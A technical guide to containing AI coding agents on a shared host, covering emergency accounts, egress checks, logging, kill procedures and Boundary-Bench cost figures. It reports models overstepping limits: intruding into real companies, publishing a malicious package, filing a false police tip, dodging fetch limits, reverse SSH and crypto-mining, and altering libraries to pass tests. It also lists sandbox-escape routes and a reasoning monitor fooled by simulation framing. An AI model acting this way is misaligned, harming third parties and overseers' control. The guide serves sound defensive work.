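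Facebook's name servers were in smaller sites outside the main data centres. They were designed to stop advertising themselves to the internet if they lost contact with those data centres. When that happened, nobody could look up Facebook's addresses, even though the name servers were still running.

Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network or the out-of-band network, and the loss of name lookups had broken many of their repair tools. Facebook had to send people to the sites, where strict physical security slowed them down. Facebook did not explain why the out-of-band network had also failed.

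Facebook had long practised for large failures by switching off a service, a data centre or a whole region. These drills helped engineers restore services gradually, without a sudden surge in demand for power. But Facebook had never simulated the loss of its backbone network. It concluded that stronger everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is a reasonable argument for locked doors and hardened equipment, but it doesn't justify an out-of-band network that fails along with the main one.

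No AI agent was involved, but the measures that keep agents off the administrator path can create the same problem. Each new check is another service that has to work before anyone can log in. If the sign-in service runs on one of the 400 machines and stops, the administrator may have to sign in through it in order to restart it. To find such loops, the company can list everything a login needs and choose a fallback for each item:

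| What the login needs | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Name lookups | A printed list of addresses |
| Ticket system | Approval in person from a second administrator |
| Sign-in service | An emergency account on the machine itself |
| Bastion | A second bastion at another site |
| Management network | A console connection over a separate link, or a visit to the site |

NSA recommends at least two management hosts for this reason. BeyondCorp also has a fallback, designed to have as few dependencies as possible. A very small group of maintainers can replay a log of inventory changes to restore the last good state, and can push emergency changes to the access policy.

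### Emergency accounts and their testing

NCSC's *Protecting how you administer cloud services* distinguishes high-risk access, which people use to run critical components in normal times, from emergency or "break-glass" access, which they use when the normal access routes are unavailable. NICC's *Securing Privileged Access* (2022), a UK telecoms standards body's presentation on Microsoft's approach, recommends at least two emergency accounts that have permanent privileges and belong to no individual, so that a lost security key or a departing employee can't lock everyone out.

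KBI.Media's *Break Glass Accounts* warns that an emergency account must not rely on the identity provider it is meant to replace. For network equipment, CISA advises using local accounts only in emergencies, changing the password after each use and checking that someone authorised it.

These emergency accounts are especially dangerous for an agent to find because they bypass most of the checks above. Their passwords should not be on the shared host or in any store that an agent can reach. Each of the 400 machines should have a different emergency password, since a shared password would open all of them. The company could keep the passwords on two encrypted drives, in safes at different sites. The machines should accept the accounts only from the console or the management network, and every attempt to use one should alert somebody.

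A fault in an emergency account goes unnoticed until somebody tries to use it. If faults appear at random times, a yearly test leaves each one undiscovered for six months on average, and a test every three months for about six weeks. A useful test recreates the failure as well as checking the password:

1. The team cuts a test machine off from the sign-in service, the name servers and the ordinary network.
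2. An administrator who did not write the instructions fetches a drive from the safe and logs in through the console.
3. The administrator restarts a program that the team has stopped.
4. The team checks that the alert arrived and that somebody responded to it.
5. The team changes the password, updates both drives and records how long the repair took.

Continuous checks of recovery tools and procedures have helped Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, according to Richard.

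During an emergency on a shared host, an administrator may clear the firewall to find out whether it is causing the fault. Clearing it also removes every limit on the agents' connections. The emergency instructions should therefore tell the administrator to stop the agents on that host before changing its firewall.

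## Testing the separation, watching it and cutting agents off

If an administrator clears the shared host's firewall in an emergency and forgets to restore it, the coding agent can still install packages and push changes to the repository. Its ordinary work therefore gives no sign that account 2001 can now connect anywhere. Somebody has to check by trying a connection the firewall should block.

### An open connection that nobody tested

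Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows what can happen when nobody tests a network restriction. Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures the model's hacking skills with exercises in which the model must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Irregular, an outside company, built some of these exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other, and a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet.

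On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs in which its models could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day, it had found six runs in which a model had entered the systems of real organisations.

| Model | Runs | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Credentials and several hundred rows of production data at a company that shared its name with the exercise's invented target | The model recognised that the company was real and carried on |
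| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 real systems that ran a malicious package it had published, and then more of a security company's infrastructure, using that company's credentials | The public package registry removed the package after about an hour |
| An internal research model | 1 | One company's application, after a search of about 9,000 targets | The model concluded that the system was real and stopped |

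Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so months without an incident are poor evidence that a connection is closed. The victims did not help find the fault either, since the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Between finding that incident and announcing it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other cases as serious. One attempt to connect to an outside address from the test machine before the first run would probably have revealed the fault in seconds.

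Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, it thought the models had been reckless and had reasoned their way towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When it reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. So a sentence in a prompt is a weak control even when it is true. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

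On 31 August, Anthropic announced rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. It follows the same rules itself.

- By default, the test environment may connect only to the model's interface. The keys for that interface stay outside the environment, and the partner verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
- Before using a sandbox, the partner has the model look for weaknesses in it, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out. People supervise this closely, and there is no internet access.
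- The partner confirms that somebody could actually solve the exercise, since impossible tasks invite workarounds.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes outside the permitted scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

The rules also cover the wording of prompts. A prompt should use the instruction "You should not access the internet" rather than the claim "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the firewall fails, but a misconfiguration can make the claim false, and a model that relies on it may then explain away signs that it is online.

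Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. But checking the configuration before every run takes less than a minute and makes just as much sense for a coding agent.

### Checks to run before each start

The company in the running example sets up a test server for its checks, `probe.example.org`, outside its own network. The server answers web requests and is also the name server for its own domain, so it can detect name lookups as well as connections. Each attempt to reach it includes a new random word. If one of these words reaches the server, it alerts the team, even if the command on the shared host reported a failure.

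Account 2001 makes every attempt in this table except the last.

| Kind of check | Attempt | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden, direct | Connect to the test server's numeric address, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Refused |
| Forbidden, direct | Make the same connection from a script that another script started | Refused |
| Forbidden, direct | Send a name lookup to the company's name server | Refused |
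| Forbidden, direct | Connect to port 22 on the billing server and the bastion | Refused |
| Forbidden, direct | Connect to the metadata endpoint | Refused |
| Forbidden, indirect | Ask the proxy for the test server and the billing server | 403 error |
| Forbidden, indirect | Ask the proxy for a listed test name that leads to the metadata endpoint | Refused by the proxy |
| Forbidden, indirect | Connect to port 3129, which only the documentation tool may use | Refused |
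| Forbidden, indirect | Ask the host's own resolver for a random name under `probe.example.org` | No answer |
| Forbidden, indirect | Open the sockets of the administrator's key agent and of Docker | Permission denied |
| Forbidden, indirect | Run a command through `sudo`, and schedule a job | Refused |
| Forbidden, indirect | Write to the administrator's startup files | Permission denied |
| Forbidden, indirect | Ask the package mirror to store a file, and to fetch one from the test server | Refused |
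| Permitted | Send the model service a one-word prompt, download a small package and read the billing project | All succeed |
| Administrator | From the bastion, contact port 22 on the shared host and the billing server | Both answer |

Several of the indirect checks cover access that a simpler test would miss. Even if account 2001 can't read the administrator's key files, it may still have access to the key agent's socket. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs agents, warns that a command inside a sandbox can write startup files and hooks, which are scripts that other programs run automatically, and that these can later run outside the sandbox. On the shared host, a script added to the administrator's startup files would run under account 1000 at the next login, with that account's network access.

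A check can also pass for the wrong reason. A connection to the test server fails if the server is down, and an IPv6 connection fails if the host has no IPv6 route. If an attempt fails but the firewall's counter for account 2001 doesn't rise, something other than the firewall rule stopped it, and the rule is still untested.

The administrator's check stops at the greeting that an SSH server sends to anyone who connects, because a full login needs a person to touch a security key. The bastion runs this check every minute and copies the result to the shared host. The check fails if the latest result is negative or more than five minutes old. After any change to the firewall, an administrator should also log in fully.

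These lines in the agent's service file run the checks:

```
[Service]
ExecStartPre=+/usr/local/lib/agent-checks/admin-path
ExecStartPre=+/usr/local/lib/agent-checks/save-counters
ExecStartPre=/usr/local/lib/agent-checks/attempts
ExecStartPre=+/usr/local/lib/agent-checks/compare-counters
```

systemd runs them in order and does not start the agent if one of them fails. The plus sign makes a script run as root, which it needs to read the firewall's counters. The third script has no plus sign, so it runs under account 2001 with the same limits as the agent. If it ran as root or from an administrator's terminal, it would test somebody else's permissions. Root should own all four scripts so that the agent can't edit them. Davidovich and colleagues follow the same rule in Boundary-Bench, which discards a test environment when a check fails.

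A passed test shows only that the separation worked at the start, and somebody may clear the firewall an hour later. A timer can repeat the refusal checks while the agent works and cut the agent off if one fails. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a check every five minutes would have run about 120 times during the shortest run.

The table also covers only routes that somebody has thought of. A model can search for others, as Anthropic's partners now do, and this is worth doing whenever the design changes. The team should run the search in a disposable copy of the host that holds no real credentials.

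### When the agent misuses a permitted connection

Even if every check in the table passes, an agent could still do something it shouldn't through a destination it is allowed to use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes such cases. Claude models used a flaw in a website's software to run commands on its server, submitted sensitive forms on real sites, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the effects minimal.

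On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and the police department called the delay unacceptable.

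As in the gym-booking case, a list of permitted sites can't prevent this. A decrypting proxy that permits only read-only HTTP methods such as GET would probably have blocked the tip, since tip forms normally use POST. If an agent has to submit some forms, the team needs to list the permitted actions at each site as well as the permitted sites.

Link shorteners are a form of indirect egress. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic limits the length of web addresses in some of its fetching tools to block unwanted actions, and several models used short links in place of long ones. A tool that checks only the address it receives will miss where a short link leads. In the running example, the proxy checks every new connection, including those that follow a redirect, so a link to an unlisted site fails. A team that gives an agent wider access to the web should add a redirect to its checks.

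Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. It also tested its new detection tools on the cases it had reported, and the tools blocked all of them. That is a good sign, although such tools usually do better on known cases than on new ones.

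### What to record

A useful record of a connection has five fields: account, program, destination, decision and task. No single part of the host knows all five.

| Field | Where it comes from | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The kernel, through the host's firewall | Connections by a service acting for the agent show the service's account |
| Program | Linux's audit system, which records what programs ask the kernel to do | For a script, the record may show only Python or the shell |
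| Destination | The proxy, which has the name; the firewall has only a numeric address | For requests through the proxy, the firewall sees only the proxy's address |
| Decision | The proxy or firewall that allowed or refused the connection | The record should include which rule applied |
| Task | The program that launched the agent | The kernel knows nothing about tasks |

In the firewall file, a line above the rule that rejects account 2001's traffic records each refusal along with the account number:

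```
meta skuid 2001 limit rate 10/minute log prefix "agent-refused " flags skuid
meta skuid 2001 counter reject
```

The limit stops a busy script from filling the disk with records, while the counter still counts every refused packet. A rule for the audit system adds the name of the program that asked for each connection:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S connect -F uid=2001 -k agent-connect
```

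Audit records also contain a login ID. Linux normally sets it when a person logs in, and it stays the same if that person switches accounts with `sudo`. An agent started by the service manager has no login ID. If a record for account 2001 shows login ID 1000, the administrator either launched the agent by hand or was working in its account.

The launcher can give each task its own password for the proxy, so that the proxy can write the task's name beside every request. This record is enough for most investigations, but it isn't proof, because two copies of the agent under one account may be able to read each other's passwords.

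The log has to include permitted connections too. In Anthropic's incidents, the path to the internet was open, so a log of only refused connections could have been empty while a model was copying a company's data.

The agent's own account of its work is worth keeping because it can help explain why a connection happened, but it shouldn't be the main record. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after a run. They would have failed to flag Mythos 5's attack because, based on its reasoning, they classified it as taking place in a simulation where it could harm nobody. A firewall records a connection to a public address the same way, whether or not the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

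The host should immediately send its records to a server where the agent can't change or delete them. That server should not be the one that collects the management network's logs. Keeping the records for a year is reasonable, given that Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. At 1,000 connections a day and 300 bytes per connection, a year's records would take about 110 megabytes.

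### Which signals to act on

Most refused connections are harmless. For instance, software libraries often try to send usage statistics, which the proxy blocks. If every refusal raised an alert, people would soon learn to ignore alerts, so the response to a signal should depend on how likely it is to have an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Likely innocent explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Many more refusals than usual | A missing entry on the allowlist | A person looks at the task within the hour |
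| A destination that no agent has used before | Somebody has just extended the allowlist | Find out who approved it and why |
| Far more data than usual going to a permitted destination | A large upload | A person compares it with the task |
| Any contact between an agent's account and a management address | A mistaken setting | Cut the agent off, then investigate |
| No records from an agent that is running | A fault in the logging | Repeat the start-up checks, and pause the agent if the fault remains |

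When an agent's connections are repeatedly refused, the number of different destinations matters more than the number of attempts. Fifty attempts to reach one statistics site probably come from a software library that retries automatically, but attempts to reach fifty different machines look like a search, as when Anthropic's research model went through about 9,000 targets.

Contact between the coding agent and a management address justifies an automatic response because none of the agent's tasks needs it. This includes contact started by an administrator, such as using a browser on the management network to open a web page that the agent is serving. The other signals need a person's judgement. If a rule is wrong about 1% of tasks and the company runs 1,000 tasks a day, it produces ten false alarms a day, and cutting off an agent each time would soon make the rule unpopular.

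Somebody also has to connect related alerts, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. One person should therefore be responsible for all alerts about a given agent.

The start-up checks can also test the alerts. They deliberately try to reach the billing server and the bastion, so the alerting system should receive a record of a refused attempt each time the agent starts. If no record arrives, either the checks did not run or the logging has failed, and the system should alert the team.

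### Firewall alerts in the ROME case

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a firewall exposed an agent's behaviour before anyone suspected the agent. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, researchers at an AI lab associated with Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, built the agent, called ROME. They trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from the results.

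Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from a team's training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as a conventional security incident, perhaps caused by a mistake in the outbound rules or by an intruder. But the violations recurred over several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

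The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its training records. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that it had started the actions responsible. In one episode, the agent had opened an SSH connection from an Alibaba cloud machine to an outside address, which let traffic back in through the same connection. It had also used the company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked for either, and the agent didn't need to do either for its tasks.

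Rules for incoming traffic offer little protection against a connection like that, because it starts on the inside. A default-deny rule for outgoing traffic would have stopped it.

The team's first guess was sensible, since misconfigured rules and intruders cause far more alerts than agents do. The firewall's records included an address and a time but not the task that was running, so the team could trace the activity to the agent only by matching timestamps by hand. This gets harder with more agents. If 200 tasks are running when an alert arrives, the timestamp alone leaves 200 candidates. If the records had included the account and task, the team could have identified the agent on the first morning.

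*Let It Flow* describes how the team used the episodes to create training examples of safe behaviour. It does not report how long the activity lasted, how much computing time the mining used or whether the team changed its outbound rules, so the case is more useful for learning about detection than about repair.

### Cutting an agent off

When a signal justifies cutting an agent off, the team blocks its egress, revokes its credentials, stops its processes and preserves the evidence. Each step should target the agent's account or service, not the host's network connection, because disconnecting the host would also shut out the administrators who have to investigate.

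#### Block its connections

Two commands do this on the shared host:

```
nft insert rule inet agents outbound meta skuid 2001 counter reject
systemctl stop egress-proxy
```

The first command puts a new rule at the top of the list, above the one that lets the agent use the proxy. Like the other rules, it also cuts connections that are already open, but only between the agent and the proxy. The connection from the proxy to the outside service belongs to account 2002, so the proxy could still send data it has already received. The second command stops the proxy, which closes both connections. It also cuts off the documentation tool, which could otherwise continue a request for the agent.

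If several agents share the proxy, the team closes only the suspect agent's sessions. In a Kubernetes cluster, a new network policy may leave existing connections open, so the team has to close them at the gateway and at any service the agent contacts directly.

After this, the agent can no longer reach the model, so it gets no new instructions. But commands it already started will keep running on the host, and builds it triggered in the code repository will keep running elsewhere. Somebody should cancel those builds.

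#### Revoke its credentials

An administrator blocks the agent's network access first because this takes seconds and needs only one machine, while revoking credentials means contacting several services. Revoking is still urgent because a copied token keeps working after the agent is blocked. The administrator uses a dedicated laptop to revoke the agent's tokens for the repository and the model service, and deletes its registration with any identity service. Some short-lived credentials stay valid until they expire, which takes at most ten minutes for the repository token in the running example.

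#### Freeze, copy, then stop

Ending a process destroys whatever was in its memory, so the team freezes the agent first:

```
systemctl freeze coding-agent
```

The kernel then stops running the agent and the commands in its service but keeps their memory. The team also looks for other processes under account 2001, because a job the agent scheduled would belong to a different service. The team copies the process list, the open files, the agent's folders, its conversation with the model, the firewall's rules and counters, and, if it has the tools, the memory. A snapshot of a virtual machine captures the disk and memory together. These copies may contain passwords, which is another reason to revoke the credentials before making them.

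The team then ends the agent's processes:

```
systemctl kill --signal=SIGKILL coding-agent
```

An ordinary `systemctl stop` would unfreeze the agent and give its programs time to clean up, which might delete evidence. In a cluster, the team should copy a pod's files before deleting the pod, because deletion usually removes them.

#### The procedure on the shared host

Suppose a script in the agent's session tries to reach a machine on the management network.

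| Time | What happens | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:11 | The firewall refuses a connection from account 2001 to `10.0.30.14` and records it | Use its three permitted destinations |
| 14:03:13 | The alerting system runs the two blocking commands and calls the administrator | Run commands on the host |
| 14:07 | The administrator revokes the agent's credentials | Run commands on the host |
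| 14:10 | The administrator freezes the agent and finds no other processes under account 2001 | Nothing |
| 14:35 | The administrator finishes copying the evidence and ends the agent's processes | Nothing |

The administrator's SSH session to the shared host stays open because it belongs to account 1000, which none of the commands affects. If somebody mistypes a rule and locks everyone out, administrators can use the emergency accounts to get back in.

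Somebody should also add the blocking rule to the saved firewall file so that it survives a restart. While the rule is in place, the start-up checks give some protection against restarting the agent by accident. The agent can't reach the model service, so the permitted checks fail and systemd refuses to start it.

#### If the agent may be root

An agent that has become root could remove the blocking rule or stop the alerting program, so the team should start with the firewall outside the host. That firewall can block every connection the host opens or has already opened, while still letting the bastion connect to it. A snapshot taken from outside a virtual machine is more trustworthy than files copied from within it. The administrator should not type any passwords on the host.

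#### Stopping before the network is involved

A monitor can also act before a command runs. Anthropic has built a classifier for its test environments that looks for attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later found that its live blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. Unlike a firewall, a classifier can recognise a harmful action at a permitted destination. It can also make mistakes, so it works best in addition to the firewall.

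The agent should also be able to end its own task. In Anthropic's January incident, the model had accidentally made its exercise impossible. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent* reports that it tried eight times to end the task, failed, and then looked for other ways to finish. It ended up in a third party's machine. In the running example, the launcher could provide a command that ends the task and notifies its owner, and the team should test this command along with the others.

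The team should rehearse the whole procedure, perhaps every three months. They start a slow download with a harmless agent, trigger the alert halfway through and time each step. If the download continues after the block, the blocking commands missed one of the agent's connections. A colleague who is logged in to the shared host during the rehearsal can confirm that administrators stay connected.

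## What the limits cost in completed work and money

Tighter permissions make some of an agent's tasks slower and others impossible. The most detailed measurement so far is Boundary-Bench, in which Davidovich and colleagues gave coding agents the same tasks under increasingly strict rules. Every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest rules, although losing root access seems to have reduced completed work more than the network limits did.

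### The design of Boundary-Bench

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 jobs that an agent does by typing commands, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. Each pairing tried every task three times at each of three levels, for a total of 9,612 runs.

- At the open level, the agent runs as root, can write anywhere and can reach the whole internet.
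- At the second level, it runs under an ordinary account and can't become root.
- The strict level adds an egress proxy with an allowlist of 205 domains, makes most folders read-only and closes the remaining ways to gain privileges.

The allowlist is a general one for developers, adapted from the default for Claude Code's cloud version. The tasks' standard solutions use 30 outside domains. The list lacked 21 of these, and Davidovich and colleagues deliberately did not add them. Nobody told the agents about the limits, so they learned of them only from ordinary error messages.

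### Success and cost under the strict level

The success rate fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the cost of using the model rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%. The table shows five of the 12 pairs. Its last column shows cost divided by the number of completed tasks.

| Model | Completed, open | Completed, strict | Change in cost | Change in cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
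| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | +29% | +46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | +16% | +55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | +21% | +62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | +35% | +60% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | +167% | +193% |

Seven tasks became impossible at the strict level, six of them because they require the agent to write to a protected folder. The network rules alone made only one task impossible, because it needs a file available only from Hugging Face, which wasn't on the list of allowed sites.

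These seven tasks account for about 60% of Grok 4.5's extra cost. One attempt at each cost a total of $1.28 at the open level and $47.85 at the strict level. A spending limit for each task would have prevented much of the increase.

On the other 82 tasks, which Davidovich and colleagues showed to be solvable under the strict rules, the average results were as follows:

| Outcome | Open | No root | Strict |
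|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing root accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost, about three quarters. This suggests that many agents, and many of the tasks, rely on root more than on unrestricted internet access. The remaining 1.8 points can't be attributed to the network limits alone, because the strict level also changed file access and privileges, and no level restricted only the network. The split also depends on the order in which the limits were added, since a task that already fails without root can't fail again when the network closes. The 1.8 points are also small enough to be partly chance, as four of the 12 pairs did slightly better at the strict level than without root.

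The standard solutions show the effect of the network rules more clearly. At the strict level, the standard solution still worked for 50 of the 82 tasks, and Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new one for the other 32. They attributed 6 of the 32 failures to the network rules alone, 15 to the file and privilege rules alone, and 11 to a combination.

Almost all the lost work and extra cost came from those 32 tasks. Their success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and their average cost was 2.6 times as high. On the other 50, the success rate fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be due to chance, and the average cost rose by 14%. A team can therefore predict much of the effect by running its usual build and test scripts under the new rules before giving an agent any work.

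### What agents did when something was blocked

Agents rarely gave up. About a third of the strict runs with complete records included at least one refusal, and 90.5% of all refusals were for network connections. That share overstates how obstructive the network rules were, because agents and their tools often retry connections. Network refusals occurred in 500 of these runs, averaging 10.5 per affected run, while privilege refusals occurred in 283, averaging 1.4. Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of network refusals came from repeat attempts at a destination the agent had already failed to reach, some of them probably automatic retries by package installers.

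When retrying didn't help, agents looked for another way to do the job. Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, at both the open and strict levels. Under the strict level, success on one task stayed at 84% but the median cost nearly tripled. On the other, success fell from 90% to 29% and the median cost tripled. The extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building a missing tool from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

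Most, but not all, workarounds like these are harmless. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that some agents taking *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a coding test that blocks internet access, altered their local copies of software libraries when they couldn't download a fix. These changes didn't appear in the code they submitted. Testing the submitted code on a fresh machine, instead of the one the agent used, prevents such changes from affecting the result.

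### How far the results apply

Boundary-Bench uses one set of tasks, with three runs per task at each level, so small differences between models mean little. Its agents also had no warning of the limits and no list suited to their work, both of which a company could provide.

Agents can work with almost no network access if their environment is carefully prepared. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agents could connect only to their model, but each task came in a container with the project's code and libraries already in place. Claude Opus 5 completed 99.4% of the 642 tasks.

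Results with an open network can also overstate what an agent can do by itself. When Dan and colleagues still allowed internet access, one model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those results held up once they blocked GitHub. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) cites a similar case, in which one model's score on the original SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when researchers blocked access to both the network and the project's history. Part of the drop in such tests occurs because the agent can no longer cheat. In ordinary work, though, a team may want the agent to copy a published fix.

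Boundary-Bench measures what limits cost but not how much they improve safety. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports that adding an operating-system sandbox as the last of several defences cut the share of successful attacks from 30.8% to 7.7% in a test of 313 cases. The two studies used different tasks and limits, so nobody can yet say how much work a company gives up for each attack it prevents.

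### Other measured costs and savings

Other permission systems reduce completed work less. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) cites results for two of them on AgentDojo, a test in which agents do office tasks and may encounter hidden instructions. Progent, which checks each tool call against rules, lowered success on ordinary tasks from 79.4% to 76.3%. When the tasks included attacks, it raised success from 54.0% to 61.3%, so limits can increase completed work if attacks are common. CaMeL, which stops untrusted data from changing an agent's plan, completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

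In their own small experiment, Singh and Srinivasa found that a sandbox without network access cut the number of successful runs on harmless tasks to 6 of 8 in one set and 12 of 24 in another. All the failed runs required an upload. These tasks succeeded again when a service outside the sandbox made the approved uploads, much as the egress proxy does in the running example.

Checking connections takes little time in itself. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that adds a small fixed delay to each network message it handles. This delay is negligible compared with a model call, which takes 0.1 to 10 seconds. Rashidi cites IsolateGPT, which isolates an agent's tools from one another and slowed most requests by less than 30%.

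An agent's attempts to recover from a refused action can cost more than the check that refused it. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah and Sah (2026) tested two fairly small models on customer-service tasks. The safety checks stopped up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but conversations grew longer, and in most settings agents reached the goal safely less than 5% of the time. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that nobody has independently repeated the finding.

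But limits can also reduce how often an agent stops to ask permission. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that agents in Cursor, a coding tool, stop 40% less often when sandboxed. The lost prompts provided less protection than one might expect from their number. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention the more they saw.

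### When staff bypass the limits

Critics often object that strict rules make people less safe because people find ways around them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" and describes a setting that users tired of permission prompts can choose instead, which turns them all off. Rashidi also cites a review of 290 reports of misuse, which found that agent software often makes users choose between unrestricted access to files and constant requests for approval.

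It is less clear how often inconvenience is the reason. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, reports a small survey of 68 people who use coding agents, mostly engineers from the author's own professional and university circles. Only 26 were using a sandbox, and 7 had stopped. Among these 33, the most common complaints were getting networking to work and having to set everything up from scratch, each mentioned by 8 people. But of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, while 9 thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

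On the shared host, turning off the agent's prompts doesn't expand its network access, because the firewall rule for account 2001 still applies. The serious risk is that an administrator bypasses the rule by starting the agent under account 1000, which restores its access to all 405 destinations. The company can search for agents running under people's accounts, but it should also find out what the rules were preventing those people from doing.

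Clear refusal messages remove one source of frustration. Cursor's agents used to retry the same blocked command repeatedly. Haugland reports that they recovered much better once the command's output named the limit responsible. On the shared host, a proxy can send an explanation with its 403 error, but many programs don't display it. The agent's launcher could instead read the proxy's log and add a note to the command's output:

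```
pypi.org is not on this agent's allowlist.
Use https://packages.example.com instead. Do not retry.
To request pypi.org, ask the person who set this task.
```

People also need a quick way to request access to a blocked destination. The owner of the relevant part of the allowlist could aim to answer within an hour, and permission for one unusual task can expire the same evening. Prasakis notes that Docker's sandbox product shows which domains an agent has contacted and lets the user change the allowlist while the agent is running, so the task doesn't have to restart after a request is approved. On a shared host, only the allowlist's owner should be able to change it.

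Mirrors of common packages make many requests unnecessary. Three of the six standard solutions that Boundary-Bench's network rules broke had tried to install something from a Debian package server that wasn't on the list, and two of those three didn't need the package. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a network that can redirect requests for public package registries to internal mirrors, so the agent can use them without being told about them. The network can also decrypt traffic, so its developers had to configure the common package managers to accept the network's certificates.

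### An estimate for a team of ten

Suppose ten developers each give an agent five tasks a day for 20 working days, or 1,000 tasks a month. The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- The team spends $2,000 a month on models. Anthropic puts the average for Claude Code at $150 to $250 per developer.
- Each agent has its own small virtual machine for eight hours a day. *CRANE* (2026), a study of coding models, gives a price of about $0.083 an hour for a machine with one processor core and 2 GiB of memory.
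- An hour of staff time costs $75, and each additional failed task takes somebody 15 minutes to sort out.
- Without preparation, the limits have the effects that Boundary-Bench measured on solvable tasks: 7.4 points less success and, for the four Claude models, an average of 22% more model cost.
- With mirrors and quick requests, every task behaves like the 50 whose standard solutions still worked, with 2 points less success and 14% more model cost. This is optimistic.
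- Upkeep takes two hours a month without preparation and nine hours with it.

| Extra monthly cost | Limits only | Limits with mirrors and quick requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | $440 | $280 |
| Virtual machines | $133 | $133 |
| Sorting out failed tasks | $1,388 | $375 |
| Upkeep | $150 | $675 |
| Total | $2,111 | $1,463 |

Preparation saves about $650 a month here, even though it takes more than four times as much upkeep. Both totals exclude the initial set-up, and each is under 2% of the $120,000 a month that the team's working time costs.

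Fewer prompts could recover much of the money. If each developer answers 30 prompts a day at ten seconds each, cutting them by 84% saves the team 14 hours a month, worth $1,050. The team saves this time only if it lets agents work without prompts inside the limits.

The time people spend on each failed task affects the totals most. If it is an hour instead of 15 minutes, the total without preparation rises to about $6,300 and the total with preparation to about $2,600. A team can replace these assumptions with its own figures by comparing a month of work before and after the change.
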